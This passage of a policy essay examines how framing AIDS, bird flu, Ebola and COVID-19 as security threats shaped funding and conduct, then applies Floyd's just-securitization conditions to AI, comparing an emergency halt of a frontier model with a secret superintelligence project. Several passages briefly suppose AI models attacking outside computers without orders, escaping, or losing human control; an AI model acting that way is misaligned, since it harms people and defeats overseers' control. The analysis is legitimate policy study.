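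PEPFAR's design favours the religious explanation. Congress told it to spend at least a third of its prevention money on promoting abstinence until marriage, which has no obvious connection with protecting states from collapse. A Carnegie Council assessment of the early years concluded that political calculations influenced the programmes more than purely humanitarian ones did. Security was one of several arguments, and a politician unmoved by one could support the programme because of another. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* examines four major international statements on the disease and considers the security frame alongside two others, development and human rights.

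Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, accepted that framing the disease as a security threat could bring awareness and resources, but asked whether these benefits were worth the harms. The framing could shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might treat their soldiers and elites first because those groups maintain security. Donors would help only as far as their own interests required. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat would also work against efforts to have people with HIV accepted as ordinary members of society. Elbe thought securitization theory could not resolve this dilemma, though people who knew about it could try to limit the damage.

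His fears about soldiers and elites came true only in part. Resolution 1308 did put peacekeepers first. Some armies excluded people with HIV, and in 2008 a South African court ruled against the country's army for refusing to recruit or promote them, but armies had such policies before the Security Council took up AIDS. PEPFAR, which security framing supposedly helped to create, went on to support treatment for 20.6 million people. That is far more than any plausible number of soldiers and officials, so the programme was mostly a civilian one.

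The fear about donors' interests looks more justified now than it did in 2006. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced an America First Global Health Strategy, under which it negotiates a separate agreement with each country. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* that 35 countries had signed within a year, some on secret terms. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea also offered favourable access to their minerals. South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, gets no further aid, mainly because of its policies on racial injustice and its court case against Israel.

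A speech Gore made 25 years earlier is probably not to blame for this, since several presidents used security language about AIDS while spending more on it. But someone who argues that aid is worthwhile because it protects the donor has little counterargument when the donor decides it could get the same protection for less money.

### Indonesia's bird flu samples

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it killed more than half of those known to have caught it in the mid-2000s. In October 2005 President Bush suggested that soldiers might enforce a quarantine if a pandemic reached the United States. The following month he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare, and Congress approved about $6 billion over the next eight months. Most of his request was for vaccines and drugs for Americans, and about $250 million was to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks. Apart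 from the remark about soldiers, this was risk-based securitization, because it consisted of stockpiling and planning for a pandemic that might not happen.

For more than fifty years, laboratories had sent influenza viruses freely to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed them to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia, which had the most human deaths from H5N1, stopped sending its samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy that vaccine at a price few of its people could afford, and richer countries would probably have received it first.

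Indonesia made everyone less safe, including Indonesians, by withholding the samples. Scientists could no longer properly track whether the virus in the worst-affected country was adapting to people, or check that new vaccines would work against it. But withholding the samples got rich countries to negotiate, and Supari had no other way to do that.

Supari's complaint was mainly about fairness, and it would have made sense even if nobody had called influenza a security matter. But the security framing made agreement harder. Governments that saw a pandemic as a national threat ordered vaccine in advance, which gave poorer countries good reason to expect none. The framing also fed suspicion. Supari objected that the Los Alamos laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held genetic data from the viruses, and she suggested that someone might use them to make biological weapons. There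 was no evidence for this, but the fear was harder to dismiss because the other side kept describing the virus in military terms.

In 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts promising something in return, such as setting aside part of their production for the WHO in a pandemic. Companies also help pay for the laboratory network. These promises are untested because the last flu pandemic was in 2009, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to the coronavirus.

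### Soldiers and Ebola

The West African Ebola outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013. The WHO declared an international emergency in August 2014, and on 18 September the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, which more than 130 countries co-sponsored. The Council called the outbreak "a threat to international peace and security", a much stronger phrase than the one it had used about AIDS. It urged governments to send help and to lift travel bans that were isolating the affected countries.

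Two days before the vote, President Obama had announced that he would send up to 3,000 troops to Liberia to build treatment units. Even Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that normally keeps its distance from armies, had asked governments for military teams trained to handle biological hazards. New cases in Liberia were already falling by October, but the first American unit did not open until November. Nine of the 11 units that US soldiers built never treated an Ebola patient, and the other two treated 28 between them.

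The American military deployment to Liberia during the 2014 Ebola outbreak was poorly timed, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody knew in September that the outbreak would soon slow down, and the soldiers also ran laboratories and helped train health workers, which was probably more useful than the treatment units they built. By the time this help arrived, though, Liberians had done much to slow the outbreak themselves by changing how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. A security response that starts when a disease frightens distant governments will tend to come late for the people infected first.

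Soldiers did the most harm where they policed the sick. In August 2014 Liberian troops sealed off West Point, a crowded slum in Monrovia, and fired on residents who tried to leave. A teenage boy died, and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days. Elbe had worried about this kind of treatment for people with AIDS. The quarantine came a month before Resolution 2177, so the Security Council's wording can't have caused it.

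The money is just as hard to credit to the Council. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds that December, after a man had died of Ebola in Dallas and two of his nurses had caught it. Those cases alone might have persuaded legislators to approve the money.

### COVID-19 and the vaccine queue

In March 2020 President Macron told the French six times in one speech that they were at war. Hungary and Israel took exceptional measures that month. Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán govern by decree with no end date, and Israel's government allowed its domestic intelligence agency to use phone data to trace infected people's contacts. Israel's supreme court soon ruled that this use of phone data needed legislation, and Hungary's parliament ended the decree powers in June but gave the government new emergency powers at the same time.

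Most COVID-19 restrictions did not require the war metaphor. Germany closed its schools and banned gatherings even though its president said the pandemic was not a war. Hospitals were filling up, and almost any government would have restricted movement. The framing probably mattered more for less obvious choices, such as whether to use an intelligence agency to trace contacts and whether emergency powers should expire.

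Governments also kept supplies at home. By late April 2020, 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods. Each restriction made goods scarcer elsewhere and gave other governments a reason to impose their own, much as in a security dilemma. The same happened with vaccines in 2021. COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries, relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India largely stopped exporting doses that spring during a huge wave of infections. Few governments would have kept exporting in that position, and COVAX's planners should not have depended so much on one country that would need the vaccine itself.

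The Security Council did less about COVID-19 than about Ebola, although far more people were dying. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire on 23 March 2020, but the Council did not support it until 1 July, in Resolution 2532, because the United States and China spent months arguing over whether to mention the WHO. Both governments were using the pandemic to accuse each other, so a shared danger became part of their rivalry. The resolution called for a 90-day pause in most conflicts, but few armed groups observed it.

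In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, which was leaving the organization. They left the hardest question, who must share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return, to a later annex. No country could sign the agreement until members had adopted the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. Eighteen years after Indonesia stopped sending samples, governments had still not settled its complaint for diseases other than influenza.

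The United States has meanwhile been seeking its own supply of pathogen samples. Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* reports that new US health agreements tie funding to strict pathogen-sharing requirements, for the sake of American preparedness. Cullinan found that Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused the terms, mainly because of American demands for sensitive health data. Zambia held out for months, but *Trump's global health strategy is emerging. What will the Democratic Congress say?* (Emanuel, 2026) shows that it had signed by October. These deals may get samples to American laboratories quickly, but governments also learn from them to treat samples as something to bargain with, as Supari did.

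### Did the word "security" bring in the money?

Funding for outbreaks rises when they cause alarm and falls afterwards. KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026) shows that American health security funding rose after Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 and shrank in between. Congress assigned $909 million of the $5.4 billion for Ebola to health security, and by 2018 it was redirecting unspent Ebola money to general outbreak preparedness. Worldwide, health aid stayed at around $50 billion a year for seven or eight years, then rose to about $80 billion in the pandemic, according to CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) cites an estimate of $39.1 billion for 2025, the lowest level in more than 15 years.

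| Funding | Before the surge | High point | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bilateral HIV aid, as approved by Congress (KFF) | $822 million, 2003 | $5.0 billion, 2010 | $4.7 billion, 2026 |
| All health aid worldwide (CSIS and Devpolicy) | About $50 billion a year | About $80 billion, 2021 | $39.1 billion, 2025 |

We can't use these figures to separate the effects of security framing from those of the disease itself, because the worst outbreaks produce both the most security talk and the most deaths. A better test would compare diseases that kill similar numbers of people but that officials describe differently. Tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024 and AIDS about 630,000, yet Congress gave HIV $5.2 billion for 2026 and tuberculosis $390 million. Security framing might explain some of that gap, but HIV also requires lifelong treatment, and people with HIV in rich countries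 organized some of the most effective patient campaigns.

Malaria suggests that security framing isn't necessary for large funding. Bush launched a large malaria programme in 2005 with much less talk of threats to states, and American funding for it was about $1 billion in 2026, slightly more than in 2017. The claim that calling AIDS a security issue produced billions of dollars therefore doesn't hold. The framing still plausibly helped in 2000, when spending was tiny and Piot needed presidents and finance ministers to pay attention.

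Security money does not always disappear once people calm down. American spending on HIV stayed high for more than a decade after 2010. Health security's share of the US global health budget rose from 3 percent in 2017 to 10 percent in 2026, so some of the pandemic increase seems to have lasted even as the total fell.

A change of government in the United States ended the long stability of HIV funding. Donor governments' HIV funding fell from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $6.2 billion in 2025, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025*. Wexler, Kates and Oum (2026), in *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, attribute the decline to the United States, since other donors' total stayed flat. But those donors had already halved their contributions since 2011, from $3.2 billion to $1.6 billion, according to Health Policy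 Watch's *AIDS Funding Crisis*. American funding had kept the overall total stable while their interest slowly faded.

More cuts are planned. Cullinan (2026), in *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%*, cites a Public Citizen analysis that measured the 59% cut against levels before 2025. Progress against HIV may have made the cuts easier. Citizen Digital's *Global HIV funding slashed by a fifth last year* reports that new infections and AIDS deaths fell in 2025 to their lowest levels in more than 30 years, though experts think it is too early to see the full effect of lost funding. Fewer deaths cause less alarm, but they don't reduce the cost of treatment, because more than 31 million people now depend on daily or long-acting drugs to stay alive.

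### What this suggests for AI

Health emergencies show fairly clearly who gets protected first. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) finds that low-income countries, where the risks are highest, spend less than a thirtieth as much per person on pandemic preparedness as advanced economies. With AI, the scarce good is early access to models that can find and fix software flaws. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the US government may get the most capable models first, followed by other trusted partners. A hospital in Lusaka is unlikely to be one of them. Yet freely downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones at hacking, so attackers may not have to wait long. Attackers who take over the hospital's computers can also use them to attack networks in rich countries.

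The closest equivalent of a virus sample is the record of what an AI agent did during an incident. Indonesia had the samples because its people were ill, but an agent's developer usually holds its logs, often in another country, so the victim may not know there is anything to ask for. Australia's government learned about the breach of its Medicare portal three months late. Companies and the governments that regulate them therefore hold most of the power to withhold evidence, which makes the problem worse for countries without their own AI companies.

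Victims hold some of the evidence, such as which of their systems failed and how. They will be reluctant to share it if rivals could use it to attack them, or if only foreign companies benefit. An arrangement modeled on the influenza framework could give anyone who reports an incident the fix early and free of charge. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing is more likely to survive if both governments get something useful each time they report.

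The funding record is less encouraging. PEPFAR lasted partly because cutting off treatment would kill identifiable people, and doctors, churches and legislators would notice. An AI testing body has no patients, so if its budget shrinks during a quiet year, nobody is visibly worse off until a dangerous model gets through. Bills in Congress would create a permanent regulator, which should protect the money better than an emergency fund would. But PEPFAR is also permanent in American law, and Congress approved $6 billion for it in 2026, yet Cullinan reports that large sums Congress provided for global health remain unspent.

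## When treating AI as a security matter is justified

Security framing helped bring money to cyber security and global health, but it also brought secrecy, export bans and emergency powers. Whether a government should accept similar drawbacks to deal with AI is both a moral and a practical question, and securitization theorists disagree about how to answer it.

### A presumption against security

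The Copenhagen School held in its 1998 book that "desecuritization is preferable in the abstract" (quoted in E-International Relations). Wæver's reasons concern power more than exaggeration. He compared pressing a ruling elite for change to playing a game against someone who can rewrite the rules at any time. Those who run a state can call an issue a security matter to gain control of it, and he saw no easy way to stop them from doing so for selfish reasons. Critics usually reply that the elite has misused the word and that real security means something else. Wæver thought this reply kept everyone talking about security, when they should first have asked whether to treat the problem as a security matter at all.

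Rita Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, quotes Wæver's later view that the effects of any securitization would include "the narrowing of choice" and more power for a smaller elite. He still supported securitization in some cases. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, notes that Wæver approved of Europeans treating a return to their own violent past as a danger, because this discouraged them from treating each other as dangers.

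Claudia Aradau objected to securitization on democratic grounds in 2004. Democratic procedures are slow and open so that people can contest decisions, whereas security requires speed and divides people into those to protect and those to fear. She therefore wanted to stop framing issues in terms of security. For example, she proposed describing women caught up in sex trafficking as workers, not as victims or illegal migrants. The debate would then be about economics and rights, and officials could less easily treat the women as a danger.

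Paul Roe, one of the four scholars in the exchange, accepts the contrast between the "debate and deliberation" of normal politics and the "silence and speed" of securitization. But he agrees with Floyd that parliaments usually pass emergency laws themselves, and argues that securitization can hardly be bad for democracy if parliaments keep a prominent role. He adds that a legislature can deliberate slowly and still approve something cruel.

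Roe's distinction between how officials decide and what they then do is useful for judging AI measures. The commerce secretary's directive against Anthropic in June 2026 would trouble Aradau because the secretary consulted neither Congress nor the public and kept his reasons secret. A law that let an official stop the same model, but required a hearing and court review, would trouble her less. Still, a legislature can vote without deliberating, as in the invented case, where parliament passed the minister's bill in two days without hearings.

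### Why Floyd needs the threat to be real

Floyd began *The Morality of Security* (2019) with two events from 2013. In May, two men murdered a soldier in London, and critics asked why the security services, which had known of both men for years, had not stopped them. Two weeks later, newspapers published Snowden's documents on mass surveillance, and many people were outraged at how much the services were doing. Floyd thought the public was right to sometimes want securitization and also to distrust it, but that scholars had no systematic way to tell when it was justified.

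Floyd modelled her conditions for starting, conducting and ending securitization on just war theory, a centuries-old body of thought about when states may go to war, how they may fight and how they should make peace. Her conditions apply only to exceptional measures, so someone who merely gives an alarming speech about AI does not have to meet them. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she calls it "rhetorical" securitization when an audience accepts such a speech but nobody changes their behaviour.

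The most important condition is that the threat must be real. The Copenhagen School left this question aside, but Floyd argues that only a real threat can justify breaking rules, and that without one none of her other conditions can be met. Floyd (2024), in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, explains that "real" means supported by evidence available at the time. By this standard, the minister in the invented case may have acted permissibly if she checked the evidence properly, even though no AI agent caused the neighbour's blackout. Once investigators found the true cause, though, she would have had to end her emergency measures unless she had other good evidence of the threat.

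A threat can be existential in Floyd's sense without killing anyone. A democracy faces such a threat if a group is about to turn it into a dictatorship, even if its people and territory survive. Floyd also includes dangers caused by neglect, so no one has to intend the harm. An AI company's release of a system it should have known was dangerous would count, so her theory handles accidents better than Wæver's idea of security as a contest of wills.

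In a 2022 thesis at Central European University, Rataj objected that Floyd underestimates how hard it is to establish that a threat is real, since governments are often very uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions. This problem is serious for AI because Floyd requires a "sufficiently high probability" of harm but sets no figure, and leading experts such as Bengio and LeCun disagree about the danger. Two careful people could therefore apply the same condition and reach opposite conclusions.

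Floyd also doesn't require the audience's consent or a legitimate authority, partly because groups other than states can securitize. She thinks her other conditions, such as sincerity, guard against selfish securitization. But an honest official can misread a test result, and outsiders might notice the mistake. Leaving out consent seems a weakness for AI, where few people see the evidence.

### An emergency halt and a secret project

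Floyd's conditions give different results for two proposals. The first would let an official order a company to stop training or running a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before any court had considered the case. The second would have a government secretly try to build superintelligence before a rival did.

| Floyd's condition | Emergency halt | Secret national project |
|---|---|---|
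| **Starting:** the threat is real | Depends on tests of one model | Depends on a rival's abilities and intentions |
| What it threatens deserves protection | Yes, if people could die | Yes for a democracy, but only if it respects outsiders' basic needs |
| The actor is sincere | Doubtful if the official has a feud with the company | Doubtful if the aim is dominance or contracts |
| Expected good exceeds expected harm | Likely if the halt is short and works | Depends on the risk of losing control and on how rivals react |
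| It has better prospects than milder options | Likely if the company will not or cannot fix the fault in time | Hard to show while private American companies lead |
| **Conduct:** measures address only this threat | Stop one model, not the whole company | Difficult, because superintelligence has so many other uses |
| Measures work and do the least harm | Block one dangerous capability if that is enough | Protect existing laboratories from theft first |
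| Officials respect relevant human rights | A prompt hearing, and help for people who rely on the model | No forced labour by researchers or sabotage that endangers civilians |
| **Ending:** stop once the threat has gone | When the company fixes the fault | No clear end, even if the rival gives up |
| End it openly and at once | Publish the order lifting the halt | Officials would have to reveal that the project existed |
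| Repair the damage to prevent a relapse | Compensate a company halted by mistake | Reassure the rival and share safety findings |

The best argument for a halt power is that an official can use it without settling whether AI will cause extinction. She can act on evidence about a particular model, such as tests showing that it attacks outside computers without orders. Floyd counts lethal threats to individuals as existential, so even a cyber-attack that would kill fifty people could qualify.

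The harm of a halt may also be small compared with what it prevents. Suppose stopping a model for 90 days would cost $10 billion in lost work, and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The halt is worth it if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. The damage done by an escaped model would also be hard to undo, whereas a court can lift a mistaken halt.

Opponents can answer that the halt might not lower the chance. Other companies may offer a similar model, and attackers can download models that are only a few months behind the leading ones. Hospitals that use the halted model to find flaws in their software would lose it, while their attackers kept theirs. The case for a halt therefore depends on how well tests predict what the model does outside the laboratory and how far ahead of its rivals the model is. I expect a halt to meet Floyd's conditions occasionally,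 mostly when one company's model is clearly more dangerous than any other.

The best case for the secret project starts with good intelligence that an authoritarian government is close to superintelligence and plans to use it to coerce other countries. Such coercion would threaten the essential character of a democracy even if nobody died. Floyd (2024) argues in *States and the Obligation to Securitize* that once her conditions are met, states have an overriding duty to protect people in their own territory. Defenders could add that a treaty would take too long and that an open project would show the rival what to copy.

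Whether the project would reduce the danger depends on how the rival reacts. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a project looks worthwhile because it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control but removes a 20 percent risk from China. But if China discovered the project and sped up, so that the risk from China fell only to 15 percent, the total risk would be about 25 percent. The leaders would have made their country less safe. They would also have put people in every other country at risk, and Floyd requires them to count that harm.

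The evidence also has to support the claim that the rival is racing, and the USCC's published findings barely supported it in 2024. Officials may have better evidence that is secret, but then the public has to take the most important fact on trust.

People who think AI is harder to control have more reason to support a power to halt it, and usually less reason to support the project.

The nuclear arms race raises a similar choice. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones uses Floyd's theory to compare protecting the state from its rival through deterrence with protecting humanity from nuclear war. He argues that governments confuse symbolic threats to the nation with physical threats to everyone, and that preventing the physical threats might justify a world government. His distinction is a useful warning to anyone who treats coming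 second in AI as a threat to survival. A world government is much harder to defend because, as he admits, any harm from securitizing at the global level would also be global.

### When permission becomes duty

In her 2024 work, Floyd argues that securitization can be a duty, but only after officials have tried less harmful measures and seen them fail. Until then, it is merely permitted. She reasons that the freedom to choose among reasonable responses has moral value, and that trying the alternatives is usually the only way to be certain they don't work. The philosopher Kieran Oberman has argued that a justified war is also required unless it is too burdensome, which would leave no such gap between permission and duty. Floyd replies that imposing a duty requires more certainty than granting permission.

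Floyd says that officials must put concrete, ordinary measures in place, and that debating a problem does not count as trying to solve it. Congress has discussed several AI bills without passing them, so the United States can't yet claim that ordinary regulation of frontier models has failed. On this argument, its government may be permitted to take exceptional measures in some cases, but it doesn't yet have a duty to do so.

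Emergencies that leave no time to try anything else are an exception, so a government under missile attack does not have to attempt diplomacy first. For slower dangers, Floyd thinks officials should allow enough time to see whether a measure works. This could be days or weeks during an outbreak of dengue fever, because doctors can count new infections, and 18 months or more for emissions policy.

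AI safety rules are hard to evaluate because a regulator might need a year of incident reports to judge a new one, and companies might have replaced the models by then. If Amodei's warning of a disaster within months is right, there isn't time for such a trial. Legislators can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would show that a rule had failed, such as a second attack like the one on Hugging Face.

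When people disagree about whether ordinary measures have failed, Floyd wants officials to publicly set out the evidence on both sides and ask what a reasonable person would conclude. She also suggests that governments keep records of the threats they faced, what they tried and for how long. Officials could do this for a halt but not for a secret superintelligence project, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that such a project was a duty.

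*The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd's book on these obligations, argues that the UN Security Council has an overriding duty to act when nobody else can protect people. But the United States and China could each veto action on AI, so the Council might be unable to carry out such a duty.

### Weighing the benefits against the costs

Floyd quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who likened security to a fire engine that may run people over on its way to the fire. A threat may be real, but a government still has to consider when security measures are likely to help and when they are likely to harm people.

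| Effect of security framing | Tends to appear when | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| More money | A frightening event is recent; the money lasts if identifiable people depend on it | Outbreak funding, which rose and fell; HIV treatment, which lasted longer |
| Urgency | The danger reaches those who control the budget | Ebola in Dallas |
| Political support | Security adds an argument for a coalition that already has others | American HIV aid |
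| Secrecy | The agency that judges a technology also wants to use it | The Windows flaw that the NSA kept secret |
| Exceptional powers | Officials can stretch an old law without giving public reasons | The June 2026 directive |
| Nationalism | Goods are scarce or people blame a foreign state | Vaccine and chip export controls |
| A narrower agenda | A small body has to choose which harms to examine | The British institute's loss of its work on bias |

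The benefits of treating AI as a security matter depend mostly on events and allies that nobody can arrange in advance. An alarmed minister, for example, cannot count on a lasting budget. Legislators have much more influence over the drawbacks, because they can decide who holds a power, for how long, and what the holder must publish. They can therefore reduce the drawbacks without giving up much of the benefit.

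Some critics of Wæver think a danger can be grave enough to outweigh his presumption against securitization. Critical Legal Thinking reports their argument that governments should securitize climate change to mobilize the resources needed to address it. People could make the same argument about AI, but security language rarely achieves much by itself, as the climate emergency declarations showed.

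A narrow securitization is more likely than a general one to do more good than harm. Stopping one dangerous model requires quick action from one company, and officials can soon see whether it worked. Declaring all AI a threat to national survival would give officials a reason to classify research, exclude foreign scientists and neglect unfair decisions by software.

### Is ordinary law too slow?

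Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policies than identifying threats. They want governments to handle AI through conventional policymaking, without routinely treating it as a security matter. Risk management doesn't need an enemy, so rivals can take part. Ordinary regulators can also weigh safety against other goods, such as cheaper medicine, which is difficult once officials have said survival is at stake. For AI, risk management would mean published testing standards, incident reports, licences for the riskiest systems and liability for harm.

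One objection to relying on ordinary regulation is that it can be too slow. Fifteen months after President Biden ordered AI companies to report on their most powerful models, officials had still not finished the detailed rule. By contrast, Anthropic complied with the June 2026 directive almost at once. If AI systems start improving themselves, a regulator could spend a year writing rules for systems that are already obsolete.

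This objection applies more to writing a law than to using one. Aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash because they already had the power to do so. Legislators could likewise give an AI regulator the power to act within hours, with a hearing to follow within days. But they have to pass the law before the emergency, or an official will use whatever law is available, as the commerce secretary did in June. The speed of AI progress is mainly a reason to pass ordinary laws sooner. It is a reason for exceptional measures only when legislators did not foresee the danger.

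The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials who believe a disaster is near will stop to gather evidence and compare options, as Floyd's conditions require. Floyd answers that there is often more time than people think. In Britain, a fortnight passed between the prime minister first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the start of the legal lockdown. An AI agent could do a great deal in a fortnight, so Loader's doubt is more serious for AI. The best response is to write the conditions into law, so that officials in a hurry only have to follow it.

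Risk management also needs limits, but the legal scholar Fiona de Londras points out that Floyd's conditions do not cover lasting programmes that never look like emergencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every country to change its criminal law permanently. Fingerprint databases, passenger data collection and new offices followed. Floyd accepts de Londras's point and thinks that principles for such programmes would have to give more weight to public consent and fair procedure. A permanent system for testing AI to secret standards would need those principles more than her conditions for emergencies.

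### Four ways out

Hansen identifies four forms of desecuritization. One, *change through stabilization*, is slow. Wæver saw it in the Cold War, when each side reassured the other enough to discuss trade or human rights in less threatening terms. The conflict remained in the background and could return. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could work this way if each government accepted that the other would keep an AI industry. Hansen warns that this form tends to be conservative. It could protect the position of the two leading countries while everyone else had to accept whatever they agreed.

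In *replacement*, officials stop treating one issue as a threat as they begin treating another as one. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran improved while its officials increasingly treated northern Iraq as a security problem. The political theorist Andreas Behnke thinks replacement is unavoidable, because communities need enemies to hold them together. If he is right, American officials who stopped fearing Chinese AI might soon fear Chinese quantum computers. But replacement can be an improvement, since two governments that stopped fearing each other's AI and began to fear losing control of their own would have more reason to cooperate.

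*Rearticulation* ends the treatment of an issue as a security matter by resolving the grievance or danger behind it. For AI, this could mean an agreement with inspections that both governments trusted, or technical work that made models reliably shut down when ordered to. It is the most attractive form of desecuritization but also the hardest to achieve.

*Silencing* occurs when officials stop discussing a danger and the people exposed to it lose attention and help. Hansen's example is Sierra Leone, where women who had fought in the civil war missed out on the funding and attention that male fighters received. Officials could silence the risks of AI in a similar way through technification, if they handed those risks to experts and published nothing.

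### Sunset clauses, disclosure and review

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This would help meet Floyd's condition that securitization must stop when the threat has gone, but only if renewal is difficult. De Londras notes that several UN counterterrorism bodies have temporary mandates that members always renew. An AI halt order should therefore lapse unless officials produce new evidence about the same model, and the power to issue such orders should lapse unless legislators vote to keep it.

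Disclosure lets other people check whether the threat was real. After Snowden revealed US surveillance programmes, President Obama said that one of them had prevented about fifty terrorist attacks, but people outside government had little way to check. After halting a model, officials could publish the standard it failed and their reasons for halting it, leaving out instructions that would help an attacker. They could also publish how often their warnings were wrong. A government may have good reasons for secrecy in the first week, but it would find the same secrecy hard to justify a year later.

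Independent reviewers can judge whether officials are sincere and their measures proportionate, which officials are badly placed to judge themselves. A court could lift an order aimed at a company that had merely annoyed the government, and technical advisers from outside the security agencies could tell the judge whether a milder measure would have worked. Review has to be quick, because a small company might go bankrupt before it wins its case.

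These safeguards would be much less effective for a secret superintelligence project. Legislators could set an end date, but officials could always say that the rival was about to catch up. A few members of Congress and cleared scientists could review the work, but they couldn't tell voters what they found. If the reviewers learned that the rival had no project, Floyd's conditions would require the government to stop, but it would be up to the people running the project to admit they no longer had a reason to continue.
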